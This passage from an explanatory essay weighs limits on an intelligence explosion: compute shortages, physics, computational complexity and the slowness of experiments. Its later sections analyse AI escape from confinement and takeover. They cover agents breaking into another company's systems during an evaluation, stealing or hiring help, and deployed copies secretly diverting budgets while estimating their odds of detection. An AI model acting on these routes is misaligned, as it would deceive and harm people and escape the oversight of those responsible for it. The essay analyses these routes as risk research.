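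Ord thinks there is probably a minimum time between generations of AI. Some improvements take seconds, such as rewriting the software a model uses to run its tools, but each affects only a small part of the system, so repeating them soon stops helping. Training a better model takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI took over the research, settle at a high but steady percentage rate, and then flatten as it approached some limit. The algorithms, the chips or a lack of training data could impose that limit well before AI became as intelligent as anything can be.

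### Waiting for power and data centres

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models both the length of each round of self-improvement and the shortage of physical equipment. The model starts with a number, similar to the reproduction number of a disease, that measures how much an improvement in AI speeds up later research relative to how much harder further progress has become. When this number is above 1, small gains multiply from one round to the next. If it is 2 and a round takes six months, gains can at most double every six months, no matter how much research the system does within each round.

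The software may then improve faster than companies can build data centres to run it. Burtsev measures this with "physical headroom", which is the compute available when the software reaches AGI, divided by the compute that AGI needs. A headroom of 2 means that there is twice as much as necessary. For illustration, he assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that the supply grows by about 28% a year. In the scenario he uses, the software alone would take 11.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. These assumptions imply the following delays:

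| Headroom | Delay to AGI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none |
| 2 | none | 3.8 years |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 7.7 years |

A growth rate of 28% is far below the 2.6-fold increase Epoch AI found for the latest year. If that increase continued every year, a headroom of 2 would not delay superintelligence in this scenario, because there would be more than enough time to build what was missing.

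Scarce hardware matters more if software improves faster. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software gets from AGI to superintelligence in about five and a half months. With a headroom of 2, the supply of compute would still have to grow fiftyfold, which would take about four years even if it grew 2.6-fold a year. So a very rapid software explosion could produce designs for a superintelligence years before anyone had enough hardware to run it.

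The hundredfold requirement is a guess, and it already allows for savings from better algorithms. If those savings were larger, the wait could disappear. On the other hand, Burtsev assumes that software keeps improving at the same speed while hardware falls behind. A chip shortage would probably slow research too, because researchers need chips for experiments.

### More labour or better thinking?

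Ord's other correction is that the basic equation does not describe an intelligence explosion. *A* stands for efficiency, so when it rises, the same chips can do more research of the kind they could already do. He calls this an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". If the data centre at New Carlisle could run 700,000 human-level researchers, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would let it run 700 million. Together they could form a collective superintelligence if they worked well together, even though no single researcher had become more capable.

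Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI could also research how to become more intelligent. But that research would need experiments and time too, so the equation does not guarantee a minimum rate of progress.

Tadepalli objects to measuring research by the amount of labour alone, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model avoids this by requiring AI to be capable of each task, but within a task it treats higher quality as greater efficiency, for example when an AI writes much better code. The model also includes only tasks that people can do, so the most that AI can achieve in it is to do all of them. It leaves out problems that people could never solve in practice, and solving those is what would distinguish a quality superintelligence.

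Burtsev's scale has a similar gap. It measures how much more cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, and he says it is not a universal measure of intelligence. He places AGI halfway to the limit of current methods and superintelligence at 80%, but only as illustrations. His scenarios therefore describe how quickly AI might move along the scale, assuming that superintelligence is somewhere on it.

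Trammell mentions that, besides becoming more numerous, AI researchers might develop better judgement about which research to pursue, and developers might train copies to think less alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did, because the hundred would all have shared the same biases. Better judgement could also reduce the number of experiments needed, which would help with the compute objection in a way that extra copies of the same researcher would not.

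A very large population of human-level researchers might also learn how to build a better kind of mind, which is what Bostrom means by indirect reach. We cannot predict from the estimates of λ and β whether they would succeed, because those estimates come mostly from research that reduced the computing power needed for existing abilities.

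## What stays slow or impossible however intelligent the system is?

Better software can make up for a shortage of chips, but some limits apply to every mind on any hardware. Genewein and colleagues list six: physical law, real time, the difficulty of rearranging matter, incomplete knowledge, computational complexity and logic. They add that the list is rarely enough to tell whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. Most of these limits rule out extreme achievements, and much of what people want from AI is far less extreme.

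### Physical law

No signal travels faster than light, so a message needs at least 42 thousandths of a second to get from one side of the Earth to the other. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, that would seem like 12 hours. Such a mind could not be spread over several continents and still work as a single mind at full speed, but it could fit inside one building.

Computation also needs energy. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. If every operation at the New Carlisle data centre erases a thousand bits, the whole site needs at least about 2 kilowatts, roughly what an electric kettle uses. The site can draw about 550,000 times as much, so engineers could make computation far more efficient before reaching this limit, though they may meet other obstacles first.

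Physical limits leave even more room for improvement in memory. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. For an object with the size and mass of a brain, it allows about 10<sup>42</sup> bits. The larger of the earlier estimates of a brain's storage, 62 terabytes, is only 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits.

### Experiments and construction

Real time is a tighter limit. If nobody can simulate an organism or an economy accurately enough, an experiment on it has to run at its own pace, however fast the experimenter thinks. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who heads Anthropic, thinks AI could help to double the human lifespan within five to ten years. But he notes that researchers might not know by then that they had succeeded, because patients would still have to live out the longer lifespan.

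Researchers could get an earlier answer from biomarkers, measurable signs in the body that show how fast someone is ageing. With reliable ones, they could compare treatments in months. They still wouldn't know whether a treatment lengthens life, because it might improve the biomarker without doing so. Having to wait and see whether people live longer therefore delays confirming a treatment more than it delays finding one.

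Rearranging matter takes time and energy too, and some logically possible arrangements cannot exist in a finite space. Restoring the pre-industrial atmosphere, for example, would mean removing more than a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Separating that much from the air as a pure gas would take at least four and a half years of the world's entire electricity output, even with perfect machines. Intelligence cannot lower that minimum, but a clever planner might avoid it by choosing a method that never produces pure gas, such as spreading crushed rock that reacts with carbon dioxide by itself.

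### Forecasting a chaotic system

No instrument is perfectly precise, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If they double every *T* days, a forecast stays useful for

*t* = *T* log<sub>2</sub>(*E*/*e*)

days, where *e* is the error in the first measurement and *E* is the largest error that the user can accept. Suppose that *T* is two days. Halving the first error then gains two days. Gaining 20 days means making the measurement about a thousand times as precise. This is why Amodei expects even an incredibly powerful AI to see only marginally further ahead in such systems than people and computers do now.

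Even a small gain can be useful. Suppose a new hurricane model forecasts three days ahead as well as earlier models forecast two days ahead. In the simple formula, that extra day is equivalent to starting with about 29% less error.

An extra day of warning is valuable to a city that has to evacuate. If the new model used the same measurements as the old ones, the gain would also show that earlier forecasters had not reached the limit of what anyone could predict. They would have lacked good methods as well as good measurements, and intelligence can supply better methods. But an extra day at a range of three days is no reason to expect useful forecasts of a particular storm two months ahead.

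Someone who cannot predict a system may still be able to control it. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes a remark that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Nobody can predict which way a broomstick balanced on a palm will be leaning in a minute, but small movements of the hand can keep it upright. These movements work because the broomstick is sensitive to small pushes, which is also why it is hard to predict. Control still requires frequent measurements and a way to push the system, which nobody yet has for a hurricane.

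### Questions that no program can answer

Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had written a checker that could. A second program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite, running forever if the answer was "stops" and stopping if it was "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no perfect checker can exist. The mathematician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about arithmetic unprovable, provided a program can list the axioms.

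These proofs apply to a superintelligence, but they rule out only methods that work in every case. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, and mathematicians can add an axiom when the old ones are not enough. The same limits apply to people, unless human thought does something no computer can. Genewein and colleagues mention the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can calculate, but most of the debate about AI assumes otherwise.

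### Why some problems grow so fast

Many problems that a computer can solve in principle take too long in practice. Sorting is easy, because a good method sorts a million names in about 20 million steps. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities and back to the start, is much harder. A computer could measure every route, but the number of routes explodes. A cleverer method, which Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962, builds up the best route through each group of cities and reuses the results. At a billion steps a second, the two methods take roughly this long:

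| Cities | Measuring every route | Held–Karp method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 thousandths of a second | 0.1 thousandths of a second |
| 20 | 2 years | 0.4 seconds |
| 30 | 140 trillion years | 16 minutes |
| 60 | 2 × 10<sup>63</sup> years | 130,000 years |

The better idea saves an enormous amount of work, but each extra city still slightly more than doubles the time. A computer a million times faster could therefore handle fewer than 20 more cities in the same time. If the time grew only with the square of the number of cities, that computer could handle a thousand times as many.

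Physics limits how large a problem any system can solve by trying every possibility. Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation at about 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second for each kilogram of matter. If each trial took one bit, a one-kilogram computer at that limit could try every combination of about 191 yes-or-no choices in a year. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at the same limit for ten billion years, could try every combination of about 307.

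Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the problem's size. The class P contains yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, such as whether some route is shorter than a given distance. PSPACE limits memory in the same way but not time, and it includes the analysis of many board games. Most experts believe that some NP problems have no fast solution in the worst case, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*.

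Some of these supposed limits may therefore not exist. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. A correct refutation would not necessarily make 3-SAT easy. If the number of steps grew as 2 to the power of the square root of the problem's size, a problem of size 10,000 would still take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

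### Useful answers to hard problems

Some sceptics argue from computational complexity that a superintelligence would not achieve much more than people do. As Gwern reconstructs the argument, most important tasks belong to hard complexity classes, so even the best mind can solve only slightly larger versions of them than its rivals can. It would therefore earn only slightly larger rewards and have little long-term effect on the world.

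The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, applies this to AI that designs better AI. Suppose designers with an ability of 1 can build a system with an ability of 2, and the difficulty grows with the square of the ability they aim for. With the same time and hardware for each round, the successive systems have abilities of 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and never get past 4. This limit follows from the assumptions, but it is a guess that difficulty grows with the square. Gwern also objects to holding the resources fixed. If compute quadrupled with every round, the abilities in this model would rise without limit.

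Gwern's main reply is that the theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need either. Programs have found the shortest possible route through as many as 85,900 cities, because real maps have regularities that the worst cases lack. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, researchers had by 2007 found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, which would add less than 5 kilometres to a journey of 10,000. Closing the last fraction of a per cent can take far more computation than getting that close, and a delivery company has little reason to pay for it.

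A planner can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that it can always determine its location. A program that makes random choices can sometimes give a quick answer with a small chance of error, and running it several times makes that chance negligible.

Gwern adds that the theorems ignore constant factors. As a problem grows, two programs may slow down at the same rate, while one is always a thousand times faster because of better code and specialised chips. This point is weaker when running time grows exponentially, since a thousandfold advantage then adds only about ten cities. When running time grows with the cube of the problem's size, the faster program can handle problems ten times as large.

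These replies work best when a nearly perfect answer is nearly as good as a perfect one. Guessing an encryption key is different, because a key with one wrong digit decrypts nothing and ciphers are designed to be hard to break in the typical case. Unless the cipher has a hidden weakness, intelligence does not help much with guessing a 256-bit key, but it may help an attacker find a way around the encryption. Gwern notes that the US National Security Agency has obtained secrets by stealing keys, tampering with computers in the post and exploiting faulty software, none of which requires better mathematics.

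### Small advantages over a rival

Complexity limits both sides of a contest. Neither a person nor a computer can work out perfect play in chess, but computers beat every human player because ignoring the right moves lets them search further ahead than their opponents. Gwern quotes Aaronson as saying that robots would need only imperfect rules of thumb that were better than ours to defeat humanity, even if they couldn't solve every hard problem quickly.

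A small advantage can also grow over time. If two companies start out equal and one grows 1% a month faster, it will be about 11 times as large after 20 years. The argument from complexity is therefore wrong to infer that slightly better solutions have only small consequences. The advantage may stop compounding, though, if a rival copies the better method or both companies run out of customers.

Beating a rival is also weak evidence that a system can do tasks that don't involve one. A slightly better chess player wins most games, but a theory of a disease can improve slightly and still not be good enough to cure anyone. A superintelligence might therefore outcompete people long before it could do everything they hoped it would.

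### The marginal returns to intelligence

Borrowing from economics, Amodei suggests asking how much extra intelligence adds to a task when something else is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. The other factors he lists include the speed of the outside world, data, the inherent complexity of some systems, physical law and human constraints.

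Clinical trials, the law and people's unwillingness to change their habits also cause delays, but they are not among the six fundamental limits because people can change them. Amodei thinks nuclear power and supersonic flight have had much less effect than their technical merits would allow, partly because of regulation and misplaced fears. An AI that respected people would accept some of these human constraints even if it could get round them. Because an AI without that respect would face fewer delays, the constraints are not a limit on intelligence as such.

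Amodei uses particle physics as an example of how a lack of data can limit intelligence. Physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Even superintelligent physicists might not do much better, except by getting a larger particle accelerator built sooner. In general, Amodei expects limits like this to hold intelligent systems back at first. He expects the systems to get around many of them over time, but never around physical law.

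Amodei is optimistic about biology because he thinks that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of its progress. Many came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

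He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate as 100 in one, because there is a fixed delay at the start. Suppose the necessary sequence of experiments takes four years, and AI then adds 200 years' worth of progress every year. A century of progress would take four and a half years, and a millennium would take nine.

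More intelligence can shorten some delays that seem unrelated to it. Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, because researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. As a rule, a trial of a drug with twice the benefit needs about a quarter as many patients.

### What Amodei's 2026 essays change

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei still expects about a century of scientific progress in a decade. *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives more weight to institutions. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and Amodei expects there to be more AI-designed drugs than regulators can handle unless governments reform the system. He also thinks AI simulation may soon replace some slow tests, including some animal toxicity tests.

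In 2024, Amodei predicted that AI would probably help to build better AI, but that scarce data, experiments and institutions would limit the effect on the rest of science. By September 2026, he thought the first part was happening. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reports that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit on this process. Yet his forecast for medicine hardly changed, as one would expect if experiments and approvals were the bottleneck. He still thought AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

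He is much less cautious about power. *Policy on the AI Exponential* refers to the "enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world". *The Adolescence of Technology* likens a conflict between a country that controlled powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. These statements are compatible with slow progress in medicine, because a cancer drug has to work in patients, whereas a country needs only to outwit its rivals to defeat them.

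### Many geniuses or a better mind?

Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This already meets the usual definitions of collective and speed superintelligence. Critics object that it is only an early stage. They see no reason for progress to stop just above the best human scientists, and they think a better kind of mind might need far fewer experiments than a country of geniuses would. Like Yudkowsky, they think intelligence can go far beyond the human level, since people with similar brains already differ greatly in ability.

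Any mind, however intelligent, would have to make some observations to learn biology, because biology depends on the accidents of evolution. Some people argue that a powerful enough mind might calculate much of what people now learn by experiment, since the known laws of physics are short enough to fit on a postcard. But those laws do not specify how the world started or what has happened since, so nobody could deduce from them alone that dogs exist, let alone which genes a dog has.

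The critics have a good case that a more intelligent system could manage with fewer experiments. Suppose a disease has 1,000 equally likely explanations, and each experiment takes a month and has two possible results. A researcher who tests one explanation at a time will need about 500 experiments on average, which would take more than 40 years. A better researcher might design experiments that each eliminate half of the remaining explanations, and would finish in ten months. If all ten experiments could run at once, they would take one month.

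Any researcher would need at least ten such experiments to be sure of the answer, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 512 explanations. So there is a minimum, as Amodei holds, but ordinary scientists may use far more experiments than that. He accepts that AI could choose better experiments and learn more from each. The disagreement is about how many experiments this would save, which depends on the subject. In biology it may be impossible to design an experiment that divides the explanations in half, and the true explanation may not be among the thousand.

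How much a more intelligent system can speed up research also depends on how far existing data can replace new experiments. Suppose a thousand AI agents search DNA databases for 20 hours and find an unknown enzyme. Together they have searched for 20,000 hours, about ten years of one person's working time. The agents can search data that biologists have already collected as fast as their chips allow, but finding out what an enzyme does usually means testing it in a laboratory. Critics of Amodei could answer that a better mind might infer the function from the same data, much as AlphaFold predicts protein shapes that biologists used to establish by experiment.

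Researchers could test the critics' claim using biological mechanisms that laboratories have established but not yet published. They could give successive AI models the data that preceded each discovery and count how many more experiments each model needs to identify the mechanism. If the number kept falling with each generation, Amodei's fixed delay would be shorter than he thinks. If it levelled off while the models kept improving at mathematics and programming, greater intelligence would no longer be reducing the number of experiments needed, and the remaining ones would still take as long as the cells and animals require.

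## Do resources matter more than escape from confinement?

Thinking alone can't produce a chip or a laboratory result, so a superintelligence with its own goals would need equipment and people to act for it. Early warnings often focused on whether anyone could keep the system confined, with little about where it would get these resources.

### A prisoner with slow keepers

The nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could restrict superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use them safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house, with only limited data access to their "masters" outside. If the masters thought a million times more slowly, he had "little doubt" that the prisoner could, over years of the prisoner's own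 time, come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally" set the prisoner free.

This includes the time it takes to think of the advice but leaves out the time the masters take to follow it. If they need a month, the prisoner waits about 83,000 years by its own clock. Unless it could pause itself, it might burn out before they freed it, as Vinge expected such minds to do.

Unlike the prisoner, who takes their brain along when they walk out of the house, an AI system that escapes from a data centre leaves its hardware behind. Suppose a mind needs a million chips to think a million times faster than a person. If it copies itself to a thousand rented chips, it will lose at least 99.9% of its speed. It could still think up to a thousand times faster than a person, which would be formidable, but it may not run at all if the chips have too little memory.

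### From escape to control

The usual argument that superintelligence is dangerous combines three claims: confinement will fail, the system will then gain resources, and those resources will let it overpower the people who oppose it. Vinge's thought experiment supports only the first claim. A system could escape and still achieve very little because it lacked resources, like a prisoner who gets out of jail in the middle of a desert.

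The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which came out before that summer's incidents, concluded that the AI systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), those systems would first need to become far better at carrying out long plans without help, hiding what they do, escaping supervision, getting into systems that affect the real world and stopping people from switching them off. Most of these abilities would matter as much after an escape as before it. A system that could break into any computer but could not carry out a months-long plan would probably lose what it gained.

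METR reported that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The break-in shows that AI agents can get into another organisation's computers without permission, which is one way to obtain resources. It does not show that they could keep that access once the owners noticed, or turn it into money, chips and laboratories of their own. The agents ran on computing power that OpenAI supplied, so the break-in is also weak evidence about what they could do without it.

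### What a system outside would still lack

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 post in reply to Bostrom's book, lists what a system would need before it could compete with governments. Besides computers and energy, the list includes raw materials, factories, maintenance, trained employees and lawyers to obtain permits. Most of these needs fall under five headings:

| Resource | How the system might get it | What could stop it |
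|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rent them or use other people's | Scarce supply; owners notice |
| Electricity | Rent chips that already have it | The supplier cuts it off |
| Money | Sell work, trade or steal | Competition; banks freeze accounts |
| Laboratories and factories | Pay existing ones to do the work | Permits, safety checks, slow construction |
| People willing to act for it | Pay, persuade or deceive them | They refuse, make mistakes or report it |

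According to the critique, a system would need years or decades to assemble all this. It would have to obey the law until it was strong enough to defy governments, and to become that strong it would need facilities that it could not build without permission.

A commenter answered with a scenario by Yudkowsky in which an AI designs a protein, orders it by post, and uses it to start a chain of ever more capable molecular machines. The critic replied that a parcel of protein is tiny compared with what an army needs. The commenter then suggested that the machines might double in number every 100 seconds. After two hours, or 72 doublings, there would be about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> times as many. The commenter thought this would be enough to produce a million nuclear missiles, using uranium from the sea.

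The arithmetic of doubling is right, but each doubling needs twice as much material as the last. Another commenter pointed out that seawater contains only about 3 micrograms of uranium per litre. At that concentration, a million warheads would need the uranium from about half the water in the Mediterranean. However fast the machines could multiply, they would have to move all that water past themselves in two hours. Nobody has shown that such machines are possible.

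The critique concedes that all of the practical obstacles can be overcome, and claims only that nobody could overcome them within days. This is a good objection to a sudden takeover, but not to a slow one. A system that could work for ten years without anyone stopping it would have time to rent laboratories, hire lawyers and wait for permits, as companies do.

An escaped system's income would depend on the competition. Suppose it rents ten chips for $2,000 a month each, and each chip runs one copy that earns $4,000 a month. Each copy earns enough to rent its own chip and one more, so the number of chips doubles every month, reaching about 41,000 after a year. But if the system's former owner sells the same model's work for $2,200 a month, the escaped copies can't charge more than that. The number of chips then grows by only 10% a month, reaching 31 after a year. An escaped system that was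 no better than the AI already on the market would therefore find it hard to get rich unless it stole or offered something its rivals could not.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one system could gain resources quickly enough to take over the world. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of what would have to happen. A small team and its AI, starting with resources that are tiny on a global scale, would have to find a powerful improvement in AI design and keep it secret. Within days to months, the AI would have to become better than the rest of the world combined at some mix of theft and innovation, while everyone else, including other AI systems, was also inventing things, stealing and guarding against theft.

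A system with an income of $1 billion a year would have to double it about 17 times to match the world economy, whose output is roughly $120 trillion. To do that in three months, it would have to double its income every five days. If it doubled once a year, which would still be remarkable for a large company, it would need more than 17 years.

Hanson compares the scenario to a comic-book plot in which a villain invents a genius machine in a hidden laboratory. He gives fifteen reasons for thinking it unlikely, including that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in 60 years of research, that brains seem to depend on a large amount of useful detail, and that most progress does not come from a few geniuses. He also thinks that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. A slight improvement in the brain might have been enough to make this possible, so our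 success doesn't necessarily show that a better brain brings a correspondingly large advantage.

A reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that the works Hanson cites support his assertions less strongly than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed. But Hanson's basic point doesn't depend on all fifteen reasons. If several companies have similar systems, a company that improves its own gains an advantage over its rivals, not over a world without AI. In September 2026, for example, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the same overall score on Artificial Analysis' index.

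In their 2008 debate about an intelligence explosion, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed UberTool, an imaginary company that plans to improve its own tools until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of success. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the order of inventing animal brains or human brains. They largely agreed on how high the standard was, but Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI could meet it.

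Hanson's objection is stronger against the lone project he describes than against a model that thousands of companies use, because copies of that model would start with a share of the economy instead of having to outgrow it from outside. If the copies shared a goal and could coordinate, they might use the companies' separate resources for a single purpose. A system would need to outdo the whole economy only if the whole economy opposed it, and many people might not notice the danger or might profit from ignoring it.

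### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that power, rather than intelligence, is the property to worry about. It defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. People have gained enormous power through technology with little change in their brains, and an AI could be very capable while having little power.

dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, describes how the essay contrasts two chains of cause and effect. In the superintelligence view, greater capability leads more or less inevitably to greater power, so safety depends on keeping control of very capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can intervene between capability and power. Institutions, incentives and regulation affect what a system is allowed to do, and people can demand that it prove reliable in less important work before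 they trust it with more.

Narayanan notes in a set of slides that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Even a system that could do all of a lawyer's work would still depend on people to hire it and on a court to agree to hear it.

Some definitions obscure this gap. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes a superintelligence as substantially surpassing humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. Anything that fits this description can presumably overpower us, but the definition leaves open whether a system that is far better at intellectual tasks will fit it. Military capacity, for example, depends on having soldiers as well as a skilled general.

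Dwarkesh Patel describes the same difficulty in *The mistake of conflating intelligence*. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains, and someone asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Legg and Hutter's definition avoids part of this problem because it compares agents in the same environments, so Stalin would be judged on what he could achieve as a clerk as well as what he could achieve as a dictator.

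Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, an escaped system could not get a factory through persuasion alone. But the prediction leaves a large gap, because the system may not need anyone to act against their interests. A contractor who accepts good money to install computers is serving their own interests, even if the result harms everyone later.

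It is convincing that an AI system can start out capable without having power, but how long that lasts depends on owners and governments, who often gain by giving a capable system more to do. dkalish expects the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to weaken the obstacles to AI's spread.

### The physical means of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, examined the most extreme form of the claim about overpowering people. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* With an engineer and a mathematician, he tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. A catastrophe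 that left a few thousand survivors did not count, since such a group might eventually restore the population.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) gives the study's conclusions about three scenarios:

| Scenario | Physical means the AI would need | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Control of the weapons, or influence over the people who control them | No plausible route to extinction |
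| Engineered pandemic | Laboratories, a way to spread the disease and a way to reach isolated survivors | Not possible to rule out |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | Chemical production on an industrial scale, hidden from monitors | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, but Vermeer and his colleagues think that even firing all of them would probably leave survivors, because people are so numerous and widely scattered. If everyone caught a disease that killed 99.99% of those infected, more than 800,000 people would still survive. The heating scenario came closest to disproving their hypothesis. A few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases would be enough, less than the weight of plastic that people make in a year. Industry could produce that much, but hiding the production would be extremely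 difficult.

The study found that in every scenario an AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Maintenance is a particular obstacle. If a pandemic killed most of the people who run power stations and data centres, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", and the AI would lose electricity before it could reach the last survivors.

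Capable robots could remove this obstacle, and according to a separate RAND paper, combining robotics with advanced AI could increase risks to national security. But the robots would have to maintain mines, factories and power lines as well as computers. A system that planned to outlive its maintainers would therefore need to acquire far more equipment first and hide its intentions for longer.

### How much force does a takeover need?

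*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND set the standard too high, because conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. Once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing extinction.

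This is a sound criticism of using the RAND study to dismiss the danger of a takeover. An AI that wanted control could keep engineers alive and force them to work, so it would not need to run without human maintainers. However, the Rotterdam figure counts only the people killed and leaves out what the attack required. Germany had already invaded with a large army and could credibly threaten to bomb other cities. An AI with no army could kill as many people without forcing anyone to surrender.

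Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares give a different historical argument on the companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Human groups, such as the Spanish conquistadors, have often dominated others because of fairly small advantages in science, technology and strategic planning, even though all of them had much the same brains. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI strongly superior in only one or two respects might likewise gain a decisive advantage, and that an AI's actual advantages look much larger.

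Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with only about 500 soldiers, but tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, joined him. He did not need to bring most of his resources because he found people whose interests he could use. An AI might do the same with rival companies or countries, each of which would hope to gain from helping it.

But Cortés also had steel weapons, horses and ships that a whole society had produced, and smallpox killed a large part of the population he was fighting. Similar advantages were not always enough. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survived. The conquistadors show that a small group can defeat a large society, but not that it usually will, or that better thinking was the main reason they won.

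Money might be a more reliable way to get help than an alliance. The Observatory suggests that an AI could steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do what it could not. RAND assumed that a pandemic attack would require capable robots or human assistance, and the Observatory thinks hired or deceived humans would be easier to get than robots. Paid helpers could also rent buildings and sign contracts, so money would help with many of the system's needs at once. But the helpers might expose the plan by talking to one another or to the police. If each of 100 helpers had a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others, the chance that none of them did so would be only 13%.

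### Systems that already have resources

The argument about escape depends on the system starting in confinement, but its owners may not want to confine it. A company that spent billions of dollars on a data centre wants the AI inside it to do useful work. If that work includes buying supplies or managing staff, the AI needs accounts and permission to spend money. An AI deployed this way can command chips, electricity and people without leaving the data centre.

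Vinge's reply to Drexler gives a reason to expect this. He thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able, and that competition would favour the more dangerous models. The same applies to permissions. If one company makes its AI wait for a person to approve every purchase and a rival does not, the rival can act sooner. Axios also mentions that pressure from shareholders makes it harder for the leading AI companies to maintain safeguards.

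Governments might also hand over power deliberately. The RAND study considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. In one, a government introduces AI into the chain of decisions about its weapons, so the AI doesn't have to escape confinement. The Observatory notes that the study regards the other two, deceiving the people in charge and taking control of the weapons without authorisation, as serious risks even though they would probably not cause extinction.

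An AI that has permission to use resources isn't necessarily free to use them for anything it wants. Suppose 10,000 companies each let copies of the same model manage a budget of $1 billion a year, and the copies secretly divert 1% of it. Together they would have $100 billion a year, enough to build a very large data centre. But if each company had just one chance in a thousand of discovering the diversion within the year, the chance that none of them did would be less than one in 20,000, and a single discovery could alert the rest. The copies could avoid this by taking much less or by waiting until fewer people were checking, but either would slow them down.

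The owner of a deployed system can cancel its accounts and switch off its machines, so the system may have many resources but little security. An escaped system may have few resources, but no single owner could take them away. This gives the deployed system a reason to escape even if it already has all the chips it needs. Escape would protect its position only if it could take enough of its resources with it or replace them.

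### When would escape matter most?

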